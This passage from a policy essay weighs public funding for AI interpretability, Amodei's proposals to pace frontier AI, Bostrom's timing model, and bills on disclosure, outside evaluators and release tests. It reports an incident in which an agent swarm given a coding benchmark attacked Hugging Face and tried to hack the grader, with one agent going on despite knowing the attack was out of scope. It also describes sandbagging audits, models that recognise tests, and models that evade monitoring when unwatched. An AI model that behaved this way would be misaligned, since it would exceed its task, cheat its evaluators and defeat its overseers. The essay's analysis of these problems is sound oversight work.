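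Congress may reject the proposed cuts, as it largely did with similar ones for 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. But even if Congress later restores the money, a request like this makes it harder for a university to promise a student several years of funding. Military research funding is safer. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* finds that the 2026 military research budget largely matched the president's request, which had signalled a shift of money from civilian to military agencies. American interpretability research may therefore have a better chance of public funding if it is presented as national security work.

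Agencies could choose to fund interpretability through some new channels. In a July report, the White House asked agencies to explore prizes and purchase commitments (IANS, *White House unveils science funding overhaul*, 2026), two of the tools that FAS had proposed. NSF has also started X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative for large scientific bets, which Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, describes as the first of its kind in the federal government. A single X-Labs bet on complete reverse engineering could be larger than AI Forge's entire spending on interpretability.

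Britain has been quicker. In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund that offered grants of up to £1 million and donated cloud computing. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and made its first 60 grants, to researchers in eight countries. It covers alignment in general, so interpretability gets only part of the money.

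UK AISI also does its own interpretability research. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), its researchers and others tested whether one team could tell which of five models another team had trained to underperform on purpose. The auditors couldn't do so reliably, though methods that used the models' internals looked more promising than black-box ones. A government institute can run such tests without a commercial interest in the result.

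### Whether public money can arrive in time

If the first AI Forge projects start in January 2027, they will finish at the end of that year, almost two and a half years after the Action Plan called for the programme. This is fast for DARPA, which drew up its earlier Explainable AI programme in 2015, started it in 2017 and ended it in 2021. But AI Forge will still be too slow if AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027. The Alignment Project made its first grants seven months after launch, which suggests that governments could save much of the time spent on administration, but the research would still take time.

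Suppose interpretability needs six more years of work from December 2026, and public money speeds up that work by 10% from the start of 2028. The remaining five years or so of work would then take about four and a half, so interpretability would arrive about five months sooner. That would be a good return on a few million dollars if powerful AI came in the early 2030s, but it wouldn't help if powerful AI came in 2027. A 10% speed-up is also probably more than AI Forge's 12 or so researchers could deliver by themselves.

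Only measures that make existing researchers more productive could help by 2027. Cloud credits, access to models and short fellowships can do this within months. Shone and Dunlap, for example, did their work on single neurons during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A student who starts a PhD now will finish around 2031, but governments still have reason to fund PhDs in case powerful AI comes late.

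### What academics can do without frontier models

Academics can do a lot of interpretability research without access to a leading closed model, as Arora and colleagues showed with their work on the Dallas circuit and Minder and colleagues with theirs on planted flaws.

Open models are a poorer substitute when a behaviour appears only in the most capable systems. Researchers who want to know why Mythos 5.2 recognises tests, or what Astra computes when it writes no reasoning, have to look inside those models. DARPA promises university teams access to frontier-scale models, and Marge's chart of the programme includes "frontier model credits". Credits normally pay for a model's outputs, which would be enough for the black-box challenge. But researchers studying the causes of a closed model's behaviour also need its activations, and the published rules include no promise of access to those.

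Even without that access, AI Forge could help put existing methods to use. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post that shares Marge's letter to researchers, argues that the programme is valuable as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems. This would matter if agencies are about to rely on AI anyway. But DARPA and FAS also hope the research will speed up adoption, so agencies may start to trust AI with important decisions before the tools justify it.

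### Whether companies would have paid anyway

DARPA argues that its challenges need public funding because they have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them. Marge says more bluntly, "The market will not solve this organically". This is plausible for the problem of keeping an AI agent from leaking information between classification levels, but less convincing for interpretability in general, since the leading laboratories and Goodfire already pay for their own interpretability teams.

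Public projects that duplicate these teams' work will add little, because the companies have better access and can pay higher salaries. A student trained with public money may well end up at one of these companies. The field still gains a researcher, unless the student works on capabilities.

Public money adds more where companies have pulled back or have the wrong incentives. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved staff away from complete reverse engineering, so a public grant for it is less likely to replace private spending, though the results may come too late. Independent tests of companies' tools could be useful much sooner. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to trust its own scan for flaws, so a university group could test the scan on models with planted flaws that the company hasn't been told about.

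## How policy can buy time before powerful AI

Governments can also change the order by delaying powerful AI. In 2025, Amodei proposed using export controls on chips to create a "security buffer", which would work as follows:

1. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, which slows down Chinese developers.
2. Developers in democratic countries get further ahead.
3. When they are close to powerful AI, they spend part of their lead on interpretability instead of pressing on.
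4. Once they can examine their models properly, they build powerful AI, still ahead of China.

He believed that well-enforced controls could produce a lead of one or two years. Without them, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and he thought geopolitical pressure would then make any slowdown essentially impossible.

### How much time a lead would buy

On Amodei's dates, the gap is smallest if powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027 and a reliable scan arrives in April 2030. Those dates are 12 and 40 months after the end of 2026. If democracies use *s* months of their lead to delay powerful AI, researchers would have 12 + *s* months to do work that he expected to take 40, so they would have to work 40 ÷ (12 + *s*) times as fast.

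| Lead spent | Time for research | Speed-up needed if the scan is due in April 2030 | Speed-up needed if the scan is due in April 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3.3 times | 8.3 times |
| 6 months | 18 months | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| 12 months | 24 months | 1.7 times | 4.2 times |
| 24 months | 36 months | 1.1 times | 2.8 times |

Even using a full two-year lead would be enough only if research also sped up by about 11%. Without a lead, research would have to go more than three times as fast. Amodei proposed spending only "a portion" of the lead, so the 12-month row is closer to his plan.

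A little extra time helps more if partial tools are good enough. Six months could then be enough, since Anthropic hopes to have tools by 2027 that detect most problems.

### Whether the lead exists and controls widen it

The lead relevant to the buffer is the time the nearest Chinese developer would need to catch up if American companies stopped. Nobody can measure this directly. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the lead is probably longer than that gap, but there is little sign that it is close to two years.

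Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a lead in AI means. The United States could have the best model while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Estimates put the number of American data centres at more than ten times China's, though sources define a data centre differently. The lead in models matters most for the buffer, but a government deciding whether it can safely use up that lead will also consider drones, factories and energy, and it may feel less secure than its lead in models suggests.

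Chip controls slow developers down by limiting how many experiments they can run and how large a model they can train. Chinese companies had got around them by using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, without importing any. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

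Controls that work could widen the lead faster than one might expect. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind the leader and moving at the same pace, and controls then halve its speed. Over the next year, it makes only six months' worth of progress at the old pace, while the leader makes twelve. It is then a year behind at the leader's pace, and would need two years at its own pace to reach the point the leader has already reached. If controls cut its speed by only a quarter, it would need one year.

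These figures are the best case for Amodei's plan, in which nobody evades the controls, China can't make enough chips of its own, and Chinese developers can't catch up by learning from American models and published research.

Congress was still weighing stricter controls as of December 3, The Washington Sun reported. Amodei wants the annual defence bill to include three chip measures: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

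A longer American lead gives researchers more time, but it could also provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### Whether companies would spend the lead on interpretability

No company can use all of a national lead on its own. Suppose OpenAI is two months ahead of Anthropic and eight months ahead of any Chinese company. If OpenAI pauses development to work on interpretability, Anthropic will overtake it after two months. The other six months are available only if both companies wait. The 2025 plan had no way to make them wait, which is a serious omission because American companies compete with each other at least as hard as they compete with China.

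AI companies might also spend the extra time on something other than interpretability. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to put stronger security in place, according to VandeHei and Allen. That was sensible, and a delay like this still helps interpretability as long as the researchers working on it keep going, whatever the rest of the company is doing. It would help more if the company also moved staff and chips from capabilities to interpretability.

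### Why Amodei now wants to slow AI down

In 2025, Amodei thought people could steer AI but not stop it. He still doesn't want to stop it, but in September 2026 he called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have. Training and technical progress would continue.

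Employees of the leading AI companies had used the phrase before him, in a July statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. akrolsmir's copy of the list of signatories, also titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 names by July 28, 267 of them anonymous. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

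One of Amodei's two reasons is the Hugging Face incident. The other is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. He fears that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

In July, OpenAI gave a swarm of agents a coding benchmark. They attacked Hugging Face instead and, according to Amodei, tried to hack into the benchmark's grader. One agent knew the attack was out of scope but continued, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen). The agents left so much evidence that METR, which investigated, had to hand much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

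Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei was alarmed that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation, so this is best read as an informed fear. He adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

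The incident is a better argument for slowing down than for interpretability in particular. It shows how badly a company can misjudge its own safeguards, and OpenAI needed time to repair them. But at least one agent wrote its intentions in plain English, so a monitor could have caught it without looking inside the model. A more capable swarm that wrote less down would be a much stronger argument for tools that read a model's activations.

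Amodei was unimpressed by earlier proposals to pause, which go back to 2023, because he thinks they had no good plan for using the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

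This argument is convincing for research on deception and on models that recognise tests, since researchers need models that do these things. It is less convincing for interpretability, because the early work on superposition and sparse autoencoders used tiny models. An extra year in 2023 would therefore have given interpretability researchers a longer head start.

### What companies and countries would have to agree

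Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, as Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps do not have to happen strictly in that order.

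The security buffer lacked this agreement among companies. If all the American companies slow down together, they can use their shared lead over China without losing ground to one another. Amodei believes that slowing down for longer than that would be unsafe, because a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily. Chip controls remain part of his plan because they extend the lead, which allows a longer slowdown.

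*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) suggests a more specific speed limit. A company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop behind the recent acceleration. The company could still release the model or use it for other work in the meantime. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

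*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time such measures would buy.

| Measure | Delay to AI that replaces the best AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

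The delays are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer waiting period also generously assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement. Even so, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months is only 12–18% of the smallest gap in Amodei's dates.

Postponing a single training run would gain even less time. Lifland estimates that if a company delays pretraining by six weeks but continues its other research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Companies can therefore announce an impressive-sounding pause that hardly changes when those capabilities arrive. To slow AI down significantly, they have to limit the research itself.

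### Antitrust law, rivals and verification

Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. Six days after Amodei published his September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

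Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure the talks. Guidance from regulators could make it legally safe for companies to discuss test results and standards without an exemption. It would probably do less for an agreement to slow down, because that is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. If Congress set a limit on the pace of AI development, most of the antitrust problem would be avoided, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

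Amodei's proposal had surprisingly broad support among AI companies. Altman agreed with it the day the essay appeared (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*), and so did the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of these companies, had opposed slowing down two days before the essay appeared. Neither the US nor the Chinese government backed the proposal.

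A company can publicly agree to slow down but carry on in private, since its most important models may be unreleased. Amodei therefore considers outside evaluators essential for verifying any agreement, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the writer David Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but can't punish it.

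Verification is harder still in China. Parekh's *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (2026) finds that Chinese AI leaders are not publishing warnings like those of their American counterparts. Noah Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) argues that the danger first has to frighten China too. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. Each government can use it to learn that something has gone wrong in the other country, but not how fast that country's companies are moving.

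At the end of November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China. Nobody yet knows how to verify such a pause, so his position has changed less than the headline suggests.

### Critics who want a longer delay

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead will last that long, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume the work as slowly as they could without losing the race.

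His disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how hard the problem is. If a year or two of research on current models would solve most of it, a national lead might be enough. If it takes ten years, using up the lead only postpones the danger. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is closer to Lifland's view. In a post that Smith reproduces, Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and writes that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

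Others doubt that the companies will restrain themselves at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its head, Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that freezes the current ranking would suit the leader. This is a good reason to let someone else set the rules, but it doesn't make the danger less real. Mowshowitz objects more fundamentally to Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes to raise standards by leading the industry, but Amodei admits that this also speeds up the race. If standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement doesn't justify the added speed.

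### Critics who think delay costs too much

Some critics worry mainly about losing to China. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that slowing down would help China. Amodei would reply that he wants to slow down only by as much as the American lead allows, but that requires an accurate estimate of the lead. If American companies believed they were a year ahead but were only four months ahead, they would discover the mistake too late to keep their lead.

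Others object to the controls themselves. The business newsletter Stratechery, quoted in Reece (2026), would "rather roll the dice" than accept a national or global system for regulating intelligence: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." People who hold this view might oppose pacing even if they were sure it would reduce the risk.

Bostrom (2026) makes the most careful argument about the harm of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence, if it went well, could prevent most such deaths.

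### What the best delay depends on

Bostrom's working paper asks what would be best for people who are already alive. In the simplest version, they can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for good, and could expect about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching immediately increases life expectancy when

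(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This startling result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

In practice, people can also wait and launch later, when safety research has made *x* smaller. Let *m*₀ be the share of people who die each year before superintelligence and *m*₁ the share who die each year after it. On Bostrom's assumptions, it is worth waiting as long as *x* is falling each year by more than

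*m*₀ × (1 − *x*) − *m*₁

The first term is the number of people who die each year while waiting for the launch but would have survived it. The second is the much smaller number who would have died anyway. With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk of 10%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points.

The best delay therefore depends on how fast research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20%, the formula gives these results:

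| Share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 25% | 3 years 3 months | 8% |
| 50% | 2 years 7 months | 3% |
| 90% | 1 year 3 months | 1% |

The longest delays are worthwhile when research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Someone who thinks interpretability research is hopeless and someone who thinks it will soon succeed could therefore both reasonably oppose a long delay.

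Bostrom also argues that people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that they are impatient to start it. People who dislike risking the life they have should also wait longer. People who are old or ill should prefer an earlier launch because they have less time left. If a treatment for ageing were close without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during the wait, and delays of decades could make sense. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a treatment is.

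The simple model probably overstates the harm of short delays, because it assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the world's population. With that figure and a 10% risk, waiting another year would be worthwhile even if that cut the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points.

A much larger objection is that the model ignores people not yet born. If extinction would also be bad because it prevents future generations, the main reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, rather than the ordinary deaths that happen in the meantime. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI is 10%. Waiting another year would then be worthwhile if it reduced the AI risk by just 0.09 percentage points. Bostrom acknowledges in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*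 that he set this perspective aside and that a full answer would have to include it. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the paper's support for rushing abhorrent in the present circumstances, although at 58 he is among those who might lose most from a delay.

Whoever decides when to launch powerful AI may weigh the risks and benefits differently from the public. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. If better safety techniques make such people willing to launch sooner, spreading those techniques may not always reduce the risk. For example, a company could treat an interpretability tool as a reason to launch sooner.

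Bostrom also expects the pace of safety research to change over time. He thinks it will be moderate until AGI exists, very fast for the first weeks or months afterward, when researchers can study the real system, and still fast for about another year before slowing down. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

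This supports the part of Amodei's 2025 plan that saves the lead for the last stretch, but it is harder to reconcile with slowing down now. Amodei and Bostrom disagree about when the most productive period starts. Amodei thinks current models are already similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn most of what they need. If he is right, companies can start slowing down now. If Bostrom is right, companies that slow down in 2026 may use up their lead before it would be most valuable. But Bostrom's plan requires companies to stop when the rewards for going on are greatest, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

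A pause is more useful if people can use it to learn how dangerous the system is. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers don't know the true risk and run a new test each time safety work reduces it by another 20%. The chance of failing each test equals the remaining risk, so a very dangerous system fails repeatedly, but the tests barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, without fixing a date in advance. Better interpretability tools would make the tests more informative, but this would help only if the people in charge were willing to keep waiting after a bad result.

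## Rules on disclosure, testing and release

A test makes people safer only if the company delays release when the result is bad, and a law can require that delay. The mildest rule under discussion would require developers to disclose how they use interpretability. A stricter one would let outsiders examine models' internals, and the strictest would allow a model's release only if it passed an examination.

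| Rule | What the science has to provide | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose how they use interpretability | Nothing beyond what companies already do | Small, though rivals may copy good methods and invest more |
| Outsiders examine models from the inside | Methods that outsiders can run and interpret | Faster interpretability research, with little delay to AI |
| Release depends on passing an examination | A test with a known miss rate, or a judge who can weigh weaker evidence | Later releases, and slower AI research if the rule covers models used inside the company |

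### Amodei's case for disclosure

In 2025, Amodei wanted governments to make companies publish their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and everyone could see which behaved more responsibly. He hoped this would start a "race to the top".

He opposed a legal duty to scan models, "at least at this stage", because the technique was too undeveloped for anyone to say what a law should require. That objection could stop applying as the technique improved, and he expected scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before deploying them.

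Interpretability scans are not yet reliable enough for a law to use them to clear models for release. Auditors who had a natural language autoencoder but no training data usually missed the aim planted in a model, so a law requiring that audit in 2026 would have let most such models through. The case for narrower duties is stronger. Anthropic can now estimate how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. A law could require every developer to publish such an estimate and explain how it was made, which would help outsiders decide how far to trust the developer's behavioural tests.

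Disclosure alone looks less adequate than it did in 2025. After the incidents of summer 2026, ARI and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that audits must be mandatory and independent. Amodei has also moved well beyond disclosure. In September he called on governments to make every frontier company admit outside evaluators.

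Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than that. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the main bill then before Congress. He thinks the draft could even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

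### What companies already have to disclose

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has its own law. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

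Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to look inside its models or to disclose whether it has done so. SB 53 comes closest by requiring large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. A company that relied on white-box tests for this would probably describe them, but one that relied on reading the model's chain of thought could also comply.

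Both state laws also require developers to report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. This gives developers a reason not to look for deception, because a company with good white-box tools will find more to report than one that never looks. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring all developers to look, or by treating prompt reports leniently. The post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points to aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss can usually avoid punishment.

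The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest on internal examination. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Meta refused to sign. The code's examples of evaluation methods are mostly behavioural, such as benchmarks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. But signatories must also give evaluation teams adequate access to the riskiest models, including their activations where appropriate. They must bring in independent outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches and finds nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal, because a field this small may have few qualified evaluators.

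Companies also publish white-box findings that no law requires. Anthropic's system cards have reported how often a model's internal state suggested that the model believed it was being tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra relied more on behavioural tests and reading the chain of thought. These different methods make the two companies hard to compare. A company can also stop publishing a number when it becomes embarrassing.

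A disclosure rule would help more if it required test results instead of descriptions of methods. Two companies could both truthfully write that they use interpretability before release, even if one catches 10% of planted flaws and the other 60%. Requiring explanations of a model's behaviour would be worse than requiring descriptions, because two competent analysts can easily give contradictory ones, as Mahale's work on GPT-2 showed.

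### Letting outsiders look inside

Outside evaluators can have very different kinds of access to a model. Many see only its outputs and perhaps its chain of thought. A company could also run the evaluators' experiments on its own machines and return the activations, or let them work inside the company. It would give them the most access by handing over the model itself.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require something close to that. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data, model weights and architecture on request, according to LegiSletter's summary. Evaluators could then run any white-box test they had the skill and chips for. But a second copy of the weights would give thieves another target, and a foreign rival that stole them would wipe out much of the American lead.

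Amodei's embedded evaluators would avoid that danger because the weights could stay where they are. In his September essay, he defines them as a third-party team with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.

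Access to training could matter more than access to activations, as it seems to have in the exercise with the fictional Oxford study. A rule that guaranteed outsiders access only to a model's activations could therefore leave out the most useful evidence.

Evaluators also need time and chips. Training a natural language autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 chips, or 24 chip-days. If the compute needed grows in proportion to model size, a model 100 times larger would need 2,400 chip-days. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, and finishing that much training in that time would take 800 chips. An outside group would almost certainly have to borrow them from the company it was examining.

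People already worry that evaluators depend on the companies they test. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from the companies it works with. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes METR, Apollo and Transluce as small groups that rely on whatever access they can negotiate. An evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to go easy on the company, even if nobody threatens it. A legal right to both model access and chips would remove that reason.

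Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals. METR's October assessment of the company's research speed gives some idea of how much the public will learn from such a team. The evaluators may have learned a lot, but Anthropic's redactions mean the public has to take much of it on trust.

Other companies have since promised something weaker. On December 3, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House's AI task force on deadlines for a safety accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. They are to hire external safety auditors by December 31. By the end of January, they are also to write standards for internal controls and set up independent committees to review their compliance, according to the Chinese news site IT Home and Stan (2026),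 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The accord could put auditors inside six companies within weeks, far sooner than any law could. But IT Home reports that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. Unless the definition covers hidden aims in models, a company could keep its promise without having auditors examine the models' activations.

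Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argues that a law should require them at every company.

Of the three rules, guaranteed access would probably help interpretability research the most. Academics currently have to study open models, which may lack the behaviours that matter most. If evaluators could publish what they learned about methods by studying the leading closed models, other researchers could build on it without slowing companies down much.

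### Making release depend on an examination

Three bills before Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who would examine models | What release would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard, but the government could block a model |
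| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meeting government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills differ in who examines a model and how much power the government has, and none makes release depend on an interpretability test. The SAFE AI Act looks the most likely to lead to such a test, because its evaluators would already be inside the company. Its sponsors are still asking for advice on the text, according to a November press release from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, so they could add a right to examine activations and training data.

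The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let verifiers choose their methods. An organisation that wants a verifier's licence would propose its own benchmarks, technologies and metrics, and explain how it would update them. It would lose the licence if technological change made its methods obsolete. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* counts roughly five such companies.

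After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover AI containment as well (Kelley, 2026). That is a sensible response to an escape, but containing a model doesn't help anyone find out what it is trying to do.

How much a release rule slows AI down depends on whether it covers internal use. If it doesn't, a company that has to wait before selling a model can still use it to build the next one, and the feedback loop that worries Amodei would continue. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, limit how fast capabilities grow, so the Act is also a pacing law.

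A release rule could also bring far more money into interpretability than public grants do. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day but must first undergo a 60-day examination. A tool that halved the wait would be worth $300 million to the company, about 100 times a rough estimate of what AI Forge might spend on interpretability in a year. But the company might pay for whichever tool satisfies the examiner fastest, even if another would find more flaws.

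The bills may take effect too late to shape the first models that can replace AI researchers. The AI Futures Project expects those models in 2027. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at the end of January 2027, most of its measures would begin 18 months later, in July 2028. The July FRONTIER text would give regulators 180 days to write rules and large developers a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, so the first audits could come as late as January 2028. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but without test results, officials would find it hard to show that a particular model is dangerous.

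According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so it would change less than it seems to. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the administration's change of attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Before that, officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

States may be able to act before Congress does. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. But none of the current bills overrides stronger state laws, so California could add a white-box requirement to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that how California carries out SB 53 will influence AI governance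 elsewhere.

### Whether a law should name a technique

If Congress had written a scanning law in 2024, it would probably have named the sparse autoencoder. Google DeepMind's team lost confidence in that tool within about a year, and Anthropic has since introduced others. The law would still have required companies to run the old scan, perhaps using researchers who could have been improving its replacement.

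A named test also gives companies a target. Suppose a model has a hidden aim and the required scan misses such aims 40% of the time. The company retrains the model after each failure, but this only changes how the aim appears inside the model without removing it. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 78% chance of passing within three tries and a 92% chance within five. The company may sincerely believe that the last round of training fixed the problem. A law could reduce this risk by requiring companies to report every failed scan along with the final pass.

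*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* raises the same problem with reports of escapes. If every escape from a test environment triggers a federal report, a company has to make escapes stop. Reports will fall if the company aligns the model so that it no longer tries to escape, but they will also fall if the model ends up trying only when nobody is watching. The post argues that today's misaligned models are "loud", and that training against the misbehaviour people detect mostly selects for misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

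Rules could instead require evidence that a model is safe and let companies decide how to produce it. A company could combine scans, behavioural tests and containment, and replace any of them when a better method became available. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, defends this approach in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He thinks that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work, and prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

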